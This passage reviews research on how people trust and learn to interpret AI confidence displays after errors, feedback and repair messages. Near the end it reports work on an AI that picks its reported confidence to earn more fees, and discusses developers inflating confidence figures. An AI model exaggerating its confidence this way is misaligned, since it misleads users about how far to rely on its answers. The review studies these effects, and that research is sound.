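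People may not separate trust in an AI's answers from trust in its confidence as clearly as the questionnaire does. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions and asked them to rate their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The three ratings were closely correlated (0.87 to 0.93). In the second city experiment, trust in the confidence scores and trust in the predictions were also correlated (0.65). Some of the distrust that seems to spread from the confidence scores to the answers may therefore reflect a single general impression of the AI.

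But participants' behaviour suggests that the change went beyond wording. Those with either biased AI adopted fewer of its answers than those with the calibrated one. Participants who trusted the predictions less also tended to reject more correct answers, though this correlation was fairly weak (0.35).

### The label or the feedback

Either the label or the feedback could have lowered trust, since participants received both. The arithmetic above suggests that the label caused most of the drop, because ten outcomes are weak evidence of a ten-point bias. But people often read too much into small samples. Someone who remembered confidence figures around 80% and then saw a final score of 70% might well have concluded that the AI was overconfident even without the label.

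The calibrated group's results suggest that feedback about an imperfect AI did not by itself clearly lower trust. Its members saw the same seven right answers out of ten, and their trust was not significantly lower than in the first experiment. But they had also read that their AI was well calibrated, which may have softened the effect of its three mistakes. Separating the effects of the label and the feedback would require one group with only the label and another with only the feedback.

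The skin-lesion study comes closer to testing the effect of information alone, because its participants never saw the true diagnoses. Ventura and colleagues varied what people learned before they began. One group saw no example predictions, while others saw examples of confident predictions, doubtful ones or both. A final group saw both and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's assessment. This group rated individual cases differently from the group that saw no examples, but the effects were small and inconsistent. After the researchers adjusted for participants' general willingness to trust AI and other background differences, the groups did not differ on a broader questionnaire about trust in the system.

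This fits the idea that a warning has more effect when people also see outcomes, but the two studies differ in too many ways to confirm it. The skin-lesion warning was about unstable predictions, while the city label was a direct assessment of the confidence scores. "This AI is overconfident" is also easier to remember and apply than a demonstration with altered photographs.

Ventura and colleagues also found no evidence that trust came to match the AI's performance more closely over the 15 cases. They could not fit a reliable statistical model of this change, so the finding is weak. Much improvement was unlikely anyway, since participants had no right answers to learn from.

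Despite their results, Li and colleagues recommend telling users when confidence is biased, because people cannot correct for an error they don't know about. Developers would then need to restore trust in the predictions, they add, for instance by explaining how confidence differs from accuracy. They would prefer to calibrate the confidence itself, and their data support this. Participants with the calibrated display gained about 12 points of accuracy in both experiments, whether or not they received a label and feedback. A developer who knows that a display runs ten points too high can usually subtract them before anyone sees it. A label makes more sense when the bias is discovered only after release, or when an outside tester has measured it but cannot change the display.

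## When exposed errors cost more trust or less

The 2023 betting game and the city experiment both fit the older finding that people avoid algorithms after seeing them err. In other experiments, however, people received much worse advice and their reliance fell only slightly. The reaction seems to depend largely on how users find out about an error and whether they have a better answer of their own.

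Most of these experiments tested how people react to wrong answers without displaying confidence figures, so they are only indirect evidence of how people would react to wrong answers marked 95% confident.

### Assistants with a track record

The four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tested whether an AI's past errors make it less persuasive. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on science, logic and probability, and said how sure they were of each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an OpenAI language model, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer.

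In the first four conversations, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how often participants switched to its answer. The AI displayed no confidence figure, though it could still sound confident.

| Fifth question | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
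|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure (123 people) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Participant unsure (128 people) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Participant sure, and right (106 people) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Participant sure, and right (97 people) | No | 38% | – | 48% |

The AI's record affected how persuasive it was only when participants learned the right answer after each conversation. Without that feedback, an AI that had been wrong four times out of four was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

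Even with feedback, 61% of unsure participants followed an AI that had always been wrong. Chance could explain much of this, because many of them were close to guessing. The researchers estimate that a person with confidence *c* would switch by chance with probability (1 − *c*)/2, which averaged about 40% for unsure participants and about 3% for sure ones. Both groups followed the AI roughly 20 percentage points more often than chance would predict, though among sure participants that difference could be random variation. In practice, people who were sure of their answer usually kept it, while unsure people often followed an AI they had good reason to doubt.

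Trust ratings followed a similar pattern. Unsure participants who got feedback rated how likely they would be to follow the AI in real life at 4.1 out of 7 when it had always been right, 3.9 when it had been right half the time and 2.5 when it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the ratings were 4.5, 3.9 and 3.9, differences that could be due to chance.

The last experiment, in which 263 people made the decisions, also compared a good record with no record. When the AI disagreed with participants in the first conversation, they switched to its answer 83% of the time. After the AI had given four right answers, they switched 90% of the time, which was not a significant increase. This comparison is somewhat biased against the good record, because the AI argued for the right answer more often in the first conversation than in the last. In an exploratory comparison that corrected for this,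 the rate rose from 74% to 90% (p = 0.04), but the evidence was weaker in another version of the analysis (p = 0.10).

A good record may therefore help a little, but reliance starts so high that it can't rise much. A mixed record had a larger effect, lowering the share of participants who switched to 55%. For human advisers, the record made no significant difference (51% switched after a perfect record and 45% after a mixed one). People may expect a machine to be more consistent than a person and so give its past errors more weight. The human advisers also knew less about the questions, which may have kept them from arguing well even for right answers.

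Feedback can also build trust in an accurate AI. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), trust generally rose as users watched an accurate AI perform. It dropped after users trusted the AI and got a bad result, and they then did worse on the next case.

### When advice gets worse without warning

In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) made an AI's advice get worse without telling the participants. The 131 participants first classified 216 images on their own, then did more classifications with the AI's advice at least a day later. Some sorted geometric shapes by rules they had tried to learn, and others judged whether pictures were real photographs or made by AI.

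The advice was right about 90% of the time for the first 72 images. Its accuracy then fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in successive blocks of 24 images, before returning to 90% for the last 72. Participants saw each image and the AI's answer, but no confidence figure. The paper describes no feedback on the advised images, so people could notice the decline only by comparing the advice with their own judgement.

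This comparison gave participants a fairly weak signal. Participants working alone were right roughly 68% of the time. If their errors were independent of the AI's, they would have agreed with it on about 64% of images when it was most accurate and 48% when it was least accurate, a difference of about four images in a block of 24.

The paper's abstract reports that trust rose and distrust fell after the advice got worse, but its results section and conclusion report the opposite. The coefficient for the change in trust is positive (0.17), which fits the abstract, but the text describes it as a fall. The study is therefore poor evidence either that people failed to notice the worse advice or that they noticed it and lost trust.

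The results for participants' behaviour are clearer. Their performance was measured with *d′*, which is zero for someone who cannot tell the two categories apart and rises as they get better at it. It was about 2.0 before the AI's decline, 1.3 to 1.4 during it and 2.0 again afterwards. These values correspond to about 84%, 75% and 84% right answers for someone who favours neither category. During the decline the AI was right only 60% of the time on average, so participants must have rejected much of its bad advice. When the advice contradicted the answer they had given on their own, they switched 74% of the time if the advice was right and 35% of the time if it was wrong.

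Their performance recovered as soon as the advice did, which suggests that the bad period left no lasting reluctance to use the advice. The track-record experiments had a similar result. In early conversations without feedback, participants who felt sure of their answers switched 81% of the time when the AI was right and 48% when it was wrong. Resisting some of the wrong answers did not make them more resistant in the final conversation.

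General warnings did not help much either. Peters and Scharlau told some participants to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. These participants benefited slightly less from correct advice than the others did, and were not clearly better protected from incorrect advice.

Errors damage trust more when users can recognise them immediately. In an experiment reported in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024), 300 people saw an AI name familiar and unfamiliar shapes or animals. It was 80% accurate on the first ten images, 20% on the next ten and 80% on the last ten. Participants got no feedback, but they could recognise some errors without it, such as when the AI called a rectangle a circle.

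In the paper's example, the AI says it is "certain" that an animal is a kakapo. The display had no percentages, so if the AI used this wording throughout, it expressed certainty in every wrong answer, and nothing on the screen showed which answers were more doubtful.

Participants judged the AI's answers on unfamiliar images by how well it did on familiar ones. Their odds of accepting an unfamiliar answer were about 1.6 times as high if the AI had just named a familiar item correctly. Someone who would otherwise accept half of the answers would then accept about 62%. When the AI went from mostly right to mostly wrong, average trust fell modestly, from 3.94 to 3.20 out of 7 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals.

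### Blaming the wrong adviser

Users who see a bad outcome may not know which piece of advice caused it. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with a naval battle game. Each of 26 players divided five aircraft between defending their own carrier and attacking the enemy's. One AI advised on defence and another on attack. Players decided every minute for up to seven minutes. They could follow the running score as they played, and they saw the final score at the end.

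The defence adviser made the more damaging mistake. It recommended sending several aircraft at once as soon as the enemy arrived, but players scored better when they sent them later and gradually. The timing of the attack mattered less. Yet after bad games, players often kept the same defence and delayed their attack, against the attack adviser's recommendation. Players who did change their defence after heavy losses tended to become more cautious, which took them further from what worked.

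The analysis combines the half of players who saw a confidence score beside each recommendation with the half who did not, so it does not show whether the confidence scores helped players find the faulty advice. Players also rated their trust in each adviser after every game, but the results cover only their strategies and game scores. The only evidence of misplaced blame is therefore that players changed how they played where they should not have.

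The scores may even have misled players about which advisers were better. The researchers used poorly trained advisers in the easy games and fully trained ones in the harder games. Scores were higher in the easy games, so players tended to do better with the worse advisers. A user could reasonably lose faith in the better adviser as a result. The same problem can arise outside games whenever an AI is given the hardest cases.

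### Early and late errors

The effect of a single error on trust can depend on when it happens. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people watched an AI classify 14 images for a military or social media task. For most of them, the AI wrongly flagged one harmless image as dangerous, at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. The others saw no errors. The paper describes no confidence display, and participants could judge the classifications only by looking at the images.

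Participants rated their trust once, after the last image. Average trust was lowest, at 2.72 out of 5, when a severe error came at the end, compared with 3.35 when the final error was mild. In the military task, a severe final error lowered trust by about 0.85 points compared with no error, while a mild one did not lower it. The effect of a severe final error was smaller in the social media task and could have been due to chance. The task made no significant difference overall, so this is weak evidence that people are less forgiving in a military setting.

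The timing effect may not last. People who saw an error at the beginning watched 13 correct classifications before giving their rating, while people who saw one at the end gave theirs almost immediately. A later rating might have shown no difference. Freel and colleagues also did not measure reliance.

Early errors reduce trust in an AI more than late ones, even if it performs accurately afterwards, according to *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI*, an Indiana University page summarising research by Antino Kim. *When Algorithms Err* (2023) found in laboratory tests that the timing of errors no longer had a significant effect on reliance when users had more control over how to use the predictions. This fits the earlier finding that people tolerate an imperfect algorithm better if they can modify its forecasts.

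When an error occurs may also affect trust and reliance differently. In a small student project, described in an abstract on the Berlin University Alliance's website, people trusted an AI more after an early error than after a late one, as Freel and colleagues' participants did, but how far they followed its advice did not differ. A recent error may be easy to recall when filling in a questionnaire but have little influence on the next decision.

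These experiments provide little evidence about what happens over days or weeks. Peters and Scharlau's participants came back on another day, but they had the AI's advice only in the second session. People may also react differently to an early error in a 14-image task than to an error in their first week with an AI, when they can stop using it.

### Apologies, explanations and updates

Pareek and colleagues also tested whether a message could restore trust. After the ten images with mostly wrong answers, some participants read an apology, a denial of blame, a promise to do better or a notice that the AI's model had been updated. Others read nothing. The AI then returned to 80% accuracy for everyone. The differences that the paper reports between messages imply these effects on trust, compared with no message:

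| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

The update notice raised trust above its original level. The apology did significantly better than the denial, but its smaller advantage over no message is less certain. Better answers without any message restored only part of the lost trust.

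The update was fictional and the AI was equally accurate in every group, so the notice raised trust by giving people a reason to expect improvement. A notice that an AI's confidence display had been recalibrated might work in the same way, though none of these experiments tested a corrected display. But such a notice could restore trust just as well if the recalibration had failed, at least until users saw more outcomes.

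Messages do not always help. In a trivia experiment with a language model, reported by PNNL (2025), a US national laboratory, three repair strategies led to the same recovery. Trust fell immediately after an error and recovered much more slowly than people's ratings of the answers' reliability. People apparently saw that the answers had improved but still trusted the system less because of the error, much as the betting game's participants regained their judgement but kept their bets low.

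Trust in financial advice may be similarly sensitive to errors. Han and Ko (2025), in *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, followed 294 people over three rounds and found that a single error substantially reduced trust. Attempts to repair trust may also become less effective after repeated errors. The World Economic Forum (2023) describes research in which people's trust in robots did not fully recover after three errors, even though the robots tried to repair it each time.

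In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), people generally preferred chatbot apologies that explained the error, but disagreed about what was appropriate when the chatbot had made something up. The study measured preferences, so it does not show that an explanation makes people rely on the chatbot again.

### When an error changes what people do

An error is most likely to reduce reliance when users learn about it promptly, can tell that the AI was responsible, and have an alternative to the AI's answer, such as a firm answer of their own. Several errors close together damage trust more than one error does, and a severe error can damage it more than a mild one.

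Users are likely to keep relying on an AI if they never learn the outcome of its advice, or learn it so late that they blame something else. They can also keep relying on it when they do recognise bad advice, because they may reject individual answers and continue to accept the rest. An overconfident display could remain persuasive for a long time when users ask about an unfamiliar subject and get no feedback, since they have no firm answer of their own to compare with the AI's.

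## 2026: users learn to correct a biased display from feedback

People can learn to correct for a biased display within minutes if they see whether each answer was right. In the dot experiment by Li and Steyvers, people with an overconfident or underconfident AI ended up judging its answers as well as people whose AI had neither bias. This is the clearest evidence so far of mental recalibration, but the displays in the experiment were much easier to learn from than most real ones.

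### Four displays and 50 outcomes

In the experiment, 200 participants each judged whether 50 of the AI's answers were correct, seeing only its displayed confidence, rounded to the nearest 10%. The AI was right half of the time, so accepting every answer would score 50%. Each correct judgment earned one cent, so a perfect score paid only 25 cents more than guessing. Most people finished in about nine minutes.

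| Display | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Judged correctly, first 10 trials | Judged correctly, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

At first, people with the overconfident display accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers. By the last ten trials, they accepted 19%. Their acceptance of its right answers rose from about 72% to 92%, so they had not simply become more suspicious of all its answers.

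Someone who took the overconfident display at face value, accepting answers shown with confidence above 50%, rejecting those below and guessing at exactly 50%, would have judged about 75% of the answers correctly. The group judged 87% correctly, so most of its members must have learned to require higher displayed confidence before accepting an answer.

The standard display's average confidence matched the AI's accuracy, but the display was not calibrated in the usual sense. Answers marked 60% were right about 96% of the time, and answers marked 40% were right only about 4% of the time. The distributions that Li and Steyvers used imply an expected calibration error of about 0.25. People with this display therefore also had to learn how its confidence related to accuracy, which helps explain why they started at only 62%.

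### A model of how people learn

To describe the learning, Li and Steyvers assume that people translate the displayed confidence $c_t$ on trial *t* into a perceived accuracy $v_t$, which is how likely they think the answer is to be right. The translation is a straight line in log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{v_t}{1-v_t}=b_t+w_t\,\ln\frac{c_t}{1-c_t}$$

The intercept *b*, called baseline trust, sets how people read a figure of 50%, because the log-odds of 50% are zero. The slope *w* measures their sensitivity to confidence. Someone with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 takes every figure at face value. Someone with a slope of 0 ignores the figures, and someone with a negative slope treats high confidence as a bad sign.

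After each trial, people compare what they expected with what happened. The outcome $g_t$ is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the prediction error is $\delta_t=g_t-v_t$. Both the intercept and the slope then change in proportion to this error:

$$b_{t+1}=b_t+\alpha_b\,\delta_t$$

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\alpha_w\,\delta_t\,\ln\frac{c_t}{1-c_t}$$

The learning rates $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$ set how far one outcome moves each of them. Psychologists call this kind of update the Rescorla–Wagner rule, after a theory of how animals learn from conditioning. It is also a way to fit a logistic regression one case at a time.

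The average starting values were 0.60 for the intercept and 0.69 for the slope, so a typical newcomer treated a displayed confidence of 50% as about 65%. But starting slopes varied widely, with an estimated standard deviation of 1.8, so perhaps a third of participants began with a slope below zero.

Consider what happens when this typical newcomer sees a wrong answer marked 80%. The log-odds of 80% are ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.386, so the perceived log-odds are 0.60 + 0.69 × 1.386 = 1.56, which is a probability of 0.83. Because the answer is wrong, the prediction error is −0.83. With an illustrative learning rate of 0.18 for both updates:

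- the intercept falls to 0.60 − 0.18 × 0.83 = 0.45
- the slope falls to 0.69 − 0.18 × 0.83 × 1.386 = 0.48

The perceived log-odds at 80% are now 0.45 + 0.48 × 1.386 = 1.12, a probability of 0.75.

Suppose the newcomer instead sees a right answer marked 20%. The log-odds of 20% are −1.386, so perceived accuracy starts at 0.41 and the prediction error is +0.59. The intercept rises to 0.71, but the slope falls to 0.54 because the positive error is multiplied by negative log-odds. Perceived accuracy at 20% rises to 0.49.

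| Displayed confidence | Perceived accuracy at the start | After a wrong answer at 80% | After a right answer at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 41% | 45% | 49% |
| 50% | 65% | 61% | 67% |
| 80% | 83% | 75% | 81% |

Both outcomes lower the slope, so users give the displayed figure less weight afterwards. The wrong answer at 80% even makes answers marked 20% look slightly better. Right answers at high confidence and wrong answers at low confidence raise the slope.

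### What people learned about an overconfident AI

With the standard, overconfident and underconfident displays, the average slope rose from between 0.45 and 0.65 to between 2.7 and 2.9. People came to treat differences in confidence as much more meaningful than they looked, correctly for these displays. They corrected for the bias through the intercept, which fell from 0.62 to −1.9 in the overconfident group and rose from 0.57 to 2.5 in the underconfident group.

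"Baseline trust" is a slightly misleading name for the intercept. A value of −1.9 means that people in that group read a displayed confidence of 50% as about 13%. It doesn't mean they deeply distrusted the AI, since they were accepting more of its right answers than ever.

The table below compares how users read the confidence figures with how often the answers were right. The last two columns use average intercepts and slopes, so they only roughly describe a typical person.

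| Overconfident display | Answers actually right | Perceived accuracy at the start | Perceived accuracy after 50 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 65% | 13% |
| 60% | 1% | 71% | 32% |
| 70% | 26% | 77% | 62% |
| 80% | 95% | 83% | 88% |
| 90% | 100% | 89% | 99% |

People adjusted substantially in the right direction for answers marked 50% and 60%. They still believed answers marked 70% far too readily, but these were only about 6% of all answers.

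Users in this group learned to trust answers marked 90% more, because those answers were almost always right, and to trust answers with middling figures much less. The display was overconfident by about 18 points on average, but all of the excess came from the lower figures. Many real displays are overconfident at the top of the scale, where users are most likely to accept an answer without checking. The experiment does not show whether people would learn to correct that kind of error as easily.

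Participants also judged only whether each answer was right or wrong. To score highly, they needed to find a cutoff, somewhere between 70% and 80% for this display, but didn't need to know what any single figure meant. The curves behind the table come from fitting the model to these judgments. The model's predictions matched 75% of them, which is a reasonable fit, but other explanations of what people were doing are possible.

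### Learning more from some outcomes than others

Li and Steyvers let the learning rates differ between right and wrong answers. The estimates turned out to be very uneven:

| Display | Baseline trust, after a right answer | Baseline trust, after a wrong answer | Sensitivity, after a right answer | Sensitivity, after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
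| Underconfident | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.49 |

With the overconfident display, a wrong answer mainly lowered baseline trust and hardly changed the slope. In the earlier example, a wrong answer at 80% lowered perceived accuracy at that figure from 83% to 75%. Rates of 0.46 and 0.05 produce the same drop, but they also lower perceived accuracy at 20% from 41% to 34%, whereas in the earlier example it rose to 45%. A person who learns this way concludes that the display is too high everywhere but still believes that higher figures mean a better chance of a correct answer, which is sensible when the bias is steady.

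With the overconfident display, right answers made people more sensitive to confidence, which is how the slope could rise so much even though people kept seeing confident errors. The pattern reversed with the underconfident display, where right answers at low confidence raised baseline trust and wrong answers at very low confidence showed people that the figures were worth attending to.

Li and Steyvers conclude that people prioritize the most informative feedback. This is plausible, but the estimates may not describe a deliberate strategy. The researchers assigned people to displays at random, so the groups should have started with similar learning habits. Any difference must have developed during the 50 trials or come partly from the model's fixed form. For example, people soon expected answers marked 90% to be right, so their prediction errors were small when those answers were right.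 The model can then fit the steep rise in the slope only with a high learning rate.

### When high confidence means the answer is wrong

The reversed display was just as informative as the others, but people had to accept answers with low confidence and reject those with high confidence. They began below chance, at 42%, because they interpreted the displayed confidence in the usual way.

Over the last 20 trials, 44% of this group judged 60% or fewer of the answers correctly, compared with fewer than 15% of people with each of the other displays. Li and Steyvers call these people non-learners. The cutoff is crude, since about 13% of people guessing at random would pass it, but the two groups were very different. The learners had come to treat higher displayed confidence as a sign that an answer was wrong, with an average slope of −2.15 by the end, compared with 0.01 for the non-learners.

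The non-learners did learn to stop believing the figures, since their slope started positive, like everyone else's, and ended near zero. This protected them from being misled but gave them no way to tell right answers from wrong ones. If the non-learners were right about half of the time, the learners must have reached roughly 84%, close to the scores with the other displays, for the whole group to average 69%.

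The two groups differed greatly in how fast they changed their sensitivity to confidence. After a wrong answer, the learning rate was 0.50 for learners and 0.015 for non-learners. Starting from a slope of 0.69, one wrong answer given with 70% confidence would lower a learner's slope to 0.37 and a non-learner's only to 0.68. The two groups' learning rates for baseline trust were similar.

A right answer marked 30% was about 600 times as likely with the reversed display as with the standard one, so someone who knew that these were the only two possibilities could have identified the reversal almost at once. But participants had no reason to consider a reversal. Research on how people learn relationships between quantities suggests that they start with a strong expectation that one quantity will rise with the other. *Memory, perceptual, and motor costs affect the strength of categorical encoding*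 cites an estimate that, before seeing any data, people treat a rising straight line as about ten times as likely as a falling one.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a real case of a reversed display. In identifying a young writer's answer, Gemini, GPT-4o and Grok tended to be more confident when they were wrong. A reviewer who checked only their low-confidence answers would have checked the ones more likely to be right. This was a single task, though, and a user who noticed the reversal there would be mistaken to assume it holds on other tasks.

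### Average learning curves can hide people who do not change

The reversed group's average accuracy rose steadily from 42% to 69%, but that doesn't mean everyone was slowly improving. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, found a similar problem in a larger dataset. In their experiment, 240 people used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials for each. After learning whether the AI was right, they reported how likely they thought it was to be right in future.

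People left their reported belief unchanged on 67.3% of trials. Averaged over all trials, they changed it about half as much as a Bayesian calculation recommended. On the trials where they did change it, they changed it about 95% as much as recommended. The 95% figure somewhat overstates how well people updated, because it leaves out every trial on which they should have changed their report and did not.

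People may sometimes have left the slider alone because their estimate had barely changed, for example from 70% to 71%. But the people who never moved it in 30 trials had seen outcomes as surprising as everyone else's, and their final estimates missed the AI's true accuracy by 29.5 points on average, compared with 21.1 for the others. In Li and Steyvers's model, people adjust their estimates slightly after every outcome. Some people may instead have ignored most outcomes and changed their estimates in a few large steps, which would produce much the same average curve.

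### Why a burst of errors can do more damage than a steady bias

Li and Steyvers's participants recovered well from many misleading confidence figures, whereas in the 2023 betting game a burst of five confidently wrong answers left people cautious for the rest of the session. The two results are compatible because people had different things to learn. Each of Li and Steyvers's displays followed one rule throughout, so nearly every outcome helped people learn it. In the betting game, people had begun to learn a rule when the five errors broke it. The old rule then returned, so what they had learned from the errors was wrong for the next 45 answers.

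A person who learns from prediction errors should eventually get over such a burst, as newer outcomes replace the old ones. Yet Dhuliawala and colleagues still found low bets after people's judgment had largely recovered. Li and Steyvers's model cannot explain this because it represents only how a person currently interprets the display, not their doubt about whether that interpretation will stay accurate.

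Doubt of that kind affects how much people will risk. In a lottery task in *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems*, people could use an adviser's suggestions or their own experience of which card tended to win. They took the advice less often and wagered fewer points in unstable periods. An AI that suddenly makes five confident errors may do so again, which makes it harder to predict than one that is always 20 points too confident.

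The overconfident display may still have reduced participants' trust in the AI, even as they learned to use it well. Li and Steyvers collected no bets or trust ratings, so their study can't rule this out.

The small bias in the city experiment is easier to reconcile with these results because participants there had only ten practice answers, and most people in the dot experiment had not learned much after ten answers either.

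### People who watched an adviser did not correct the bias

The strongest evidence against easy recalibration comes from an experiment with fictional human advisers. In *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers* (Stanciu and Fiser, 2022), 60 people watched two advisers guess which of two pictures showed a certain kind of alien. The participants saw the correct answer in each of 120 rounds, and every 30 rounds they saw a summary of each adviser's accuracy and average confidence. They then placed 60 bets on cases where the advisers disagreed, without seeing the pictures or learning the results.

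The main comparisons paired two equally accurate advisers, one calibrated and one whose confidence was about 15 points too high or too low. Participants who had corrected for this would have followed an underconfident adviser even when the calibrated one showed up to 15 points more confidence. Instead, participants switched advisers when the two showed nearly equal confidence. With the underconfident adviser, the switching point was about 4 points in the wrong direction. For the overconfident one, it averaged close to zero but varied a great deal between individuals.

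These people had enough evidence to detect the bias, since a statistician would need only about 40 to 60 outcomes to detect a 15-point bias at these levels of accuracy. They had also paid attention to who was more often right, because when two advisers sounded equally sure, people favoured the more accurate one by about as much as they should have. But they had not learned whose confidence was inflated.

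Several differences could explain why the dot experiment turned out better. Its participants made a judgment on every trial and immediately saw whether they had been wrong, while Stanciu and Fiser's participants mostly watched. The dot participants also had one source to learn about, which stated its confidence in plain numbers, and they could succeed by finding a cutoff. Choosing between two advisers requires translating both figures into probabilities and comparing them, which is much closer to what "mental recalibration" suggests. A person choosing between two AI systems that express confidence differently would face this harder problem.

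### Users with an opinion of their own

Unlike the participants in the dot experiment, most users know something about the question they are asking. This could help them catch errors, but it also means they have to weigh their own confidence as well as the AI's.

Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, tested this with 89 people and seven artificial advisers. Participants estimated the direction in which dots were moving and said how sure they were. They then saw the adviser's estimate and confidence, gave a final answer and learned the true direction. They did this 54 times with each adviser. One adviser was as accurate as the participant but 20 points more confident on average.

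People discounted this adviser's confidence, but much less than they should have under a Bayesian model, so the adviser still gained influence by sounding surer. In the second experiment, the researchers told participants each adviser's average accuracy and confidence. Participants still corrected too little, so ignorance of the bias cannot have been the main reason.

The practical harm was small, however. In the first experiment, final accuracy with the overly sure adviser was about 3 points below what the model achieved, a gap that could be due to chance. People lost much more accuracy by underusing good advisers. They fell 12 points short with an adviser more accurate than themselves and 8 points short with one whose confidence separated right answers from wrong ones especially well. On average, they moved only 36% of the way towards the advice, although moving about halfway would have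 been best.

The feedback did little to make people's confidence in their own answers more accurate. In the first experiment, people were right 46% of the time on their own but reported an average confidence of 69%, even after seeing hundreds of outcomes. Someone could therefore learn to read an AI's confidence correctly and still reject its answer because they are overconfident in their own.

### How far the result reaches

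The displays in the dot experiment were very informative, with an implied AUROC above 0.99 and a best possible score of 97%. Real systems are usually well below this. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that the confidence of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on mathematics problems had an AUROC of 0.79 when the model stated it after solving the problem, but 0.50, no better than chance, when the model stated it beforehand. Feedback could not teach users to extract useful information from confidence stated beforehand.

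*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) gives an example closer to the overconfident display. On medical questions, a model called Microsoft-Decision-1 was markedly overconfident, with an expected calibration error of 0.331. Its AUROC was 0.811, so its confidence still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and a user could learn to use it. But if half of the model's answers were right and its confidence was spread in the same way as in the dot experiment, even a perfect learner would judge only about 73% of the answers correctly. More outcomes would also contradict the rule the user was forming, so learning would probably take longer.

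Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that people made better decisions when an AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly. Their analysis also shows that a less accurate AI with more informative confidence can sometimes support better decisions than a more accurate one.

An AI that is right only half of the time is also unusual, and it makes learning faster. Participants saw about 25 wrong answers in 50 trials, but would have seen only two or three if the AI had been right 95% of the time. Users of an AI that accurate might need hundreds of outcomes to learn what its confidence means when it is wrong, though they would also have fewer errors to catch.

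Participants also received feedback immediately and without fail, whereas everyday users discover some errors at once, some after weeks and others never.

Finally, the participants had no option to stop using the AI, and they learned the outcome even when they had rejected its answer. In ordinary use, people mostly find out whether an answer was right when they act on it, so overconfidence should be easier to discover than underconfidence. A user who accepts an answer marked 90% may well find out that it was wrong, but one who ignores an answer marked 40% may never learn that it was right. The underconfident group in the dot experiment learned as well as the overconfident group, but might not have if rejecting an answer had also hidden the result.

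## 2026: whether inflated confidence pays over repeated use

Inflated confidence improved decisions in 2022 research where people got no feedback. In the 2026 dot experiment, people saw outcomes and learned to discount displayed confidence that was too high. The benefit of inflating confidence may therefore fade as people use an AI repeatedly.

The evidence on this is mostly indirect. The most detailed work on repeated use is a mathematical model that researchers tested on a language model, and much of the evidence from people comes from laboratory games with human advisers.

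### What users can and cannot undo

Suppose a display inflates confidence by a fixed formula that keeps the answers in the same order, so that 80% becomes 92% and 90% becomes 96%. A user who sees enough outcomes will find that answers marked 92% are right 80% of the time, and can start reading 92% as 80%. The inflated display then gives this user the same information as a calibrated one, and any advantage it had should disappear.

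This is an inference from how such displays work, not an experimental result. What happens after the advantage disappears depends on why people initially underused the AI. If they misread its confidence figures, experience would teach them to read either display correctly, and everyone would make better decisions. If they thought too highly of their own judgment, as the fact-checking study by Agarwal and colleagues suggests, they would underuse the AI again once they learned to discount its figures.

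The benefit could last longer if people correct only partly for the exaggeration, as they did in the experiment by Zonca and colleagues. Inflation could also help indirectly, because someone who accepts more of an accurate AI's answers will see it succeed more often and may keep relying on it after they stop believing its confidence figures.

A developer might inflate the figures again each time users learn to discount them. But displayed confidence cannot go above 100%, so repeated inflation squeezes the figures together. The table shows the result of inflating them up to three times, adding 1 to the log-odds each time, rounded to the nearest percent.

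| Calibrated confidence | Inflated once | Inflated twice | Inflated three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92% | 97% | 99% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% | 99% |

A user who wants to accept the 90% answers and check the 80% ones can learn to do so with the first two inflated displays, although the difference gets harder to notice. The third display shows 99% for both kinds of answer, so users can't learn to tell them apart, however much experience they have. The fixed displays in the 2022 experiment did well in a short test, but they would have had the same problem from the start.

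### The Confidence Game

In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) consider an AI that earns a fee whenever someone uses it and can choose what confidence to report in response to users, rather than following a fixed formula. They ask when exaggeration earns the AI more, which is a different question from whether it helps the user.

In their example, a software engineer has a series of features to build. For each one, an AI coding agent reports how confident it is, and the engineer either delegates the work or does it alone. In the researchers' main test, with payoffs scaled here so that a finished task is worth $1, delegating costs 10 cents whether or not the AI succeeds. Doing the task alone always works but takes effort worth 50 cents.

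| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| AI's chance of success | 85% | 15% |
| User's average gain from delegating | 75 cents | 5 cents |
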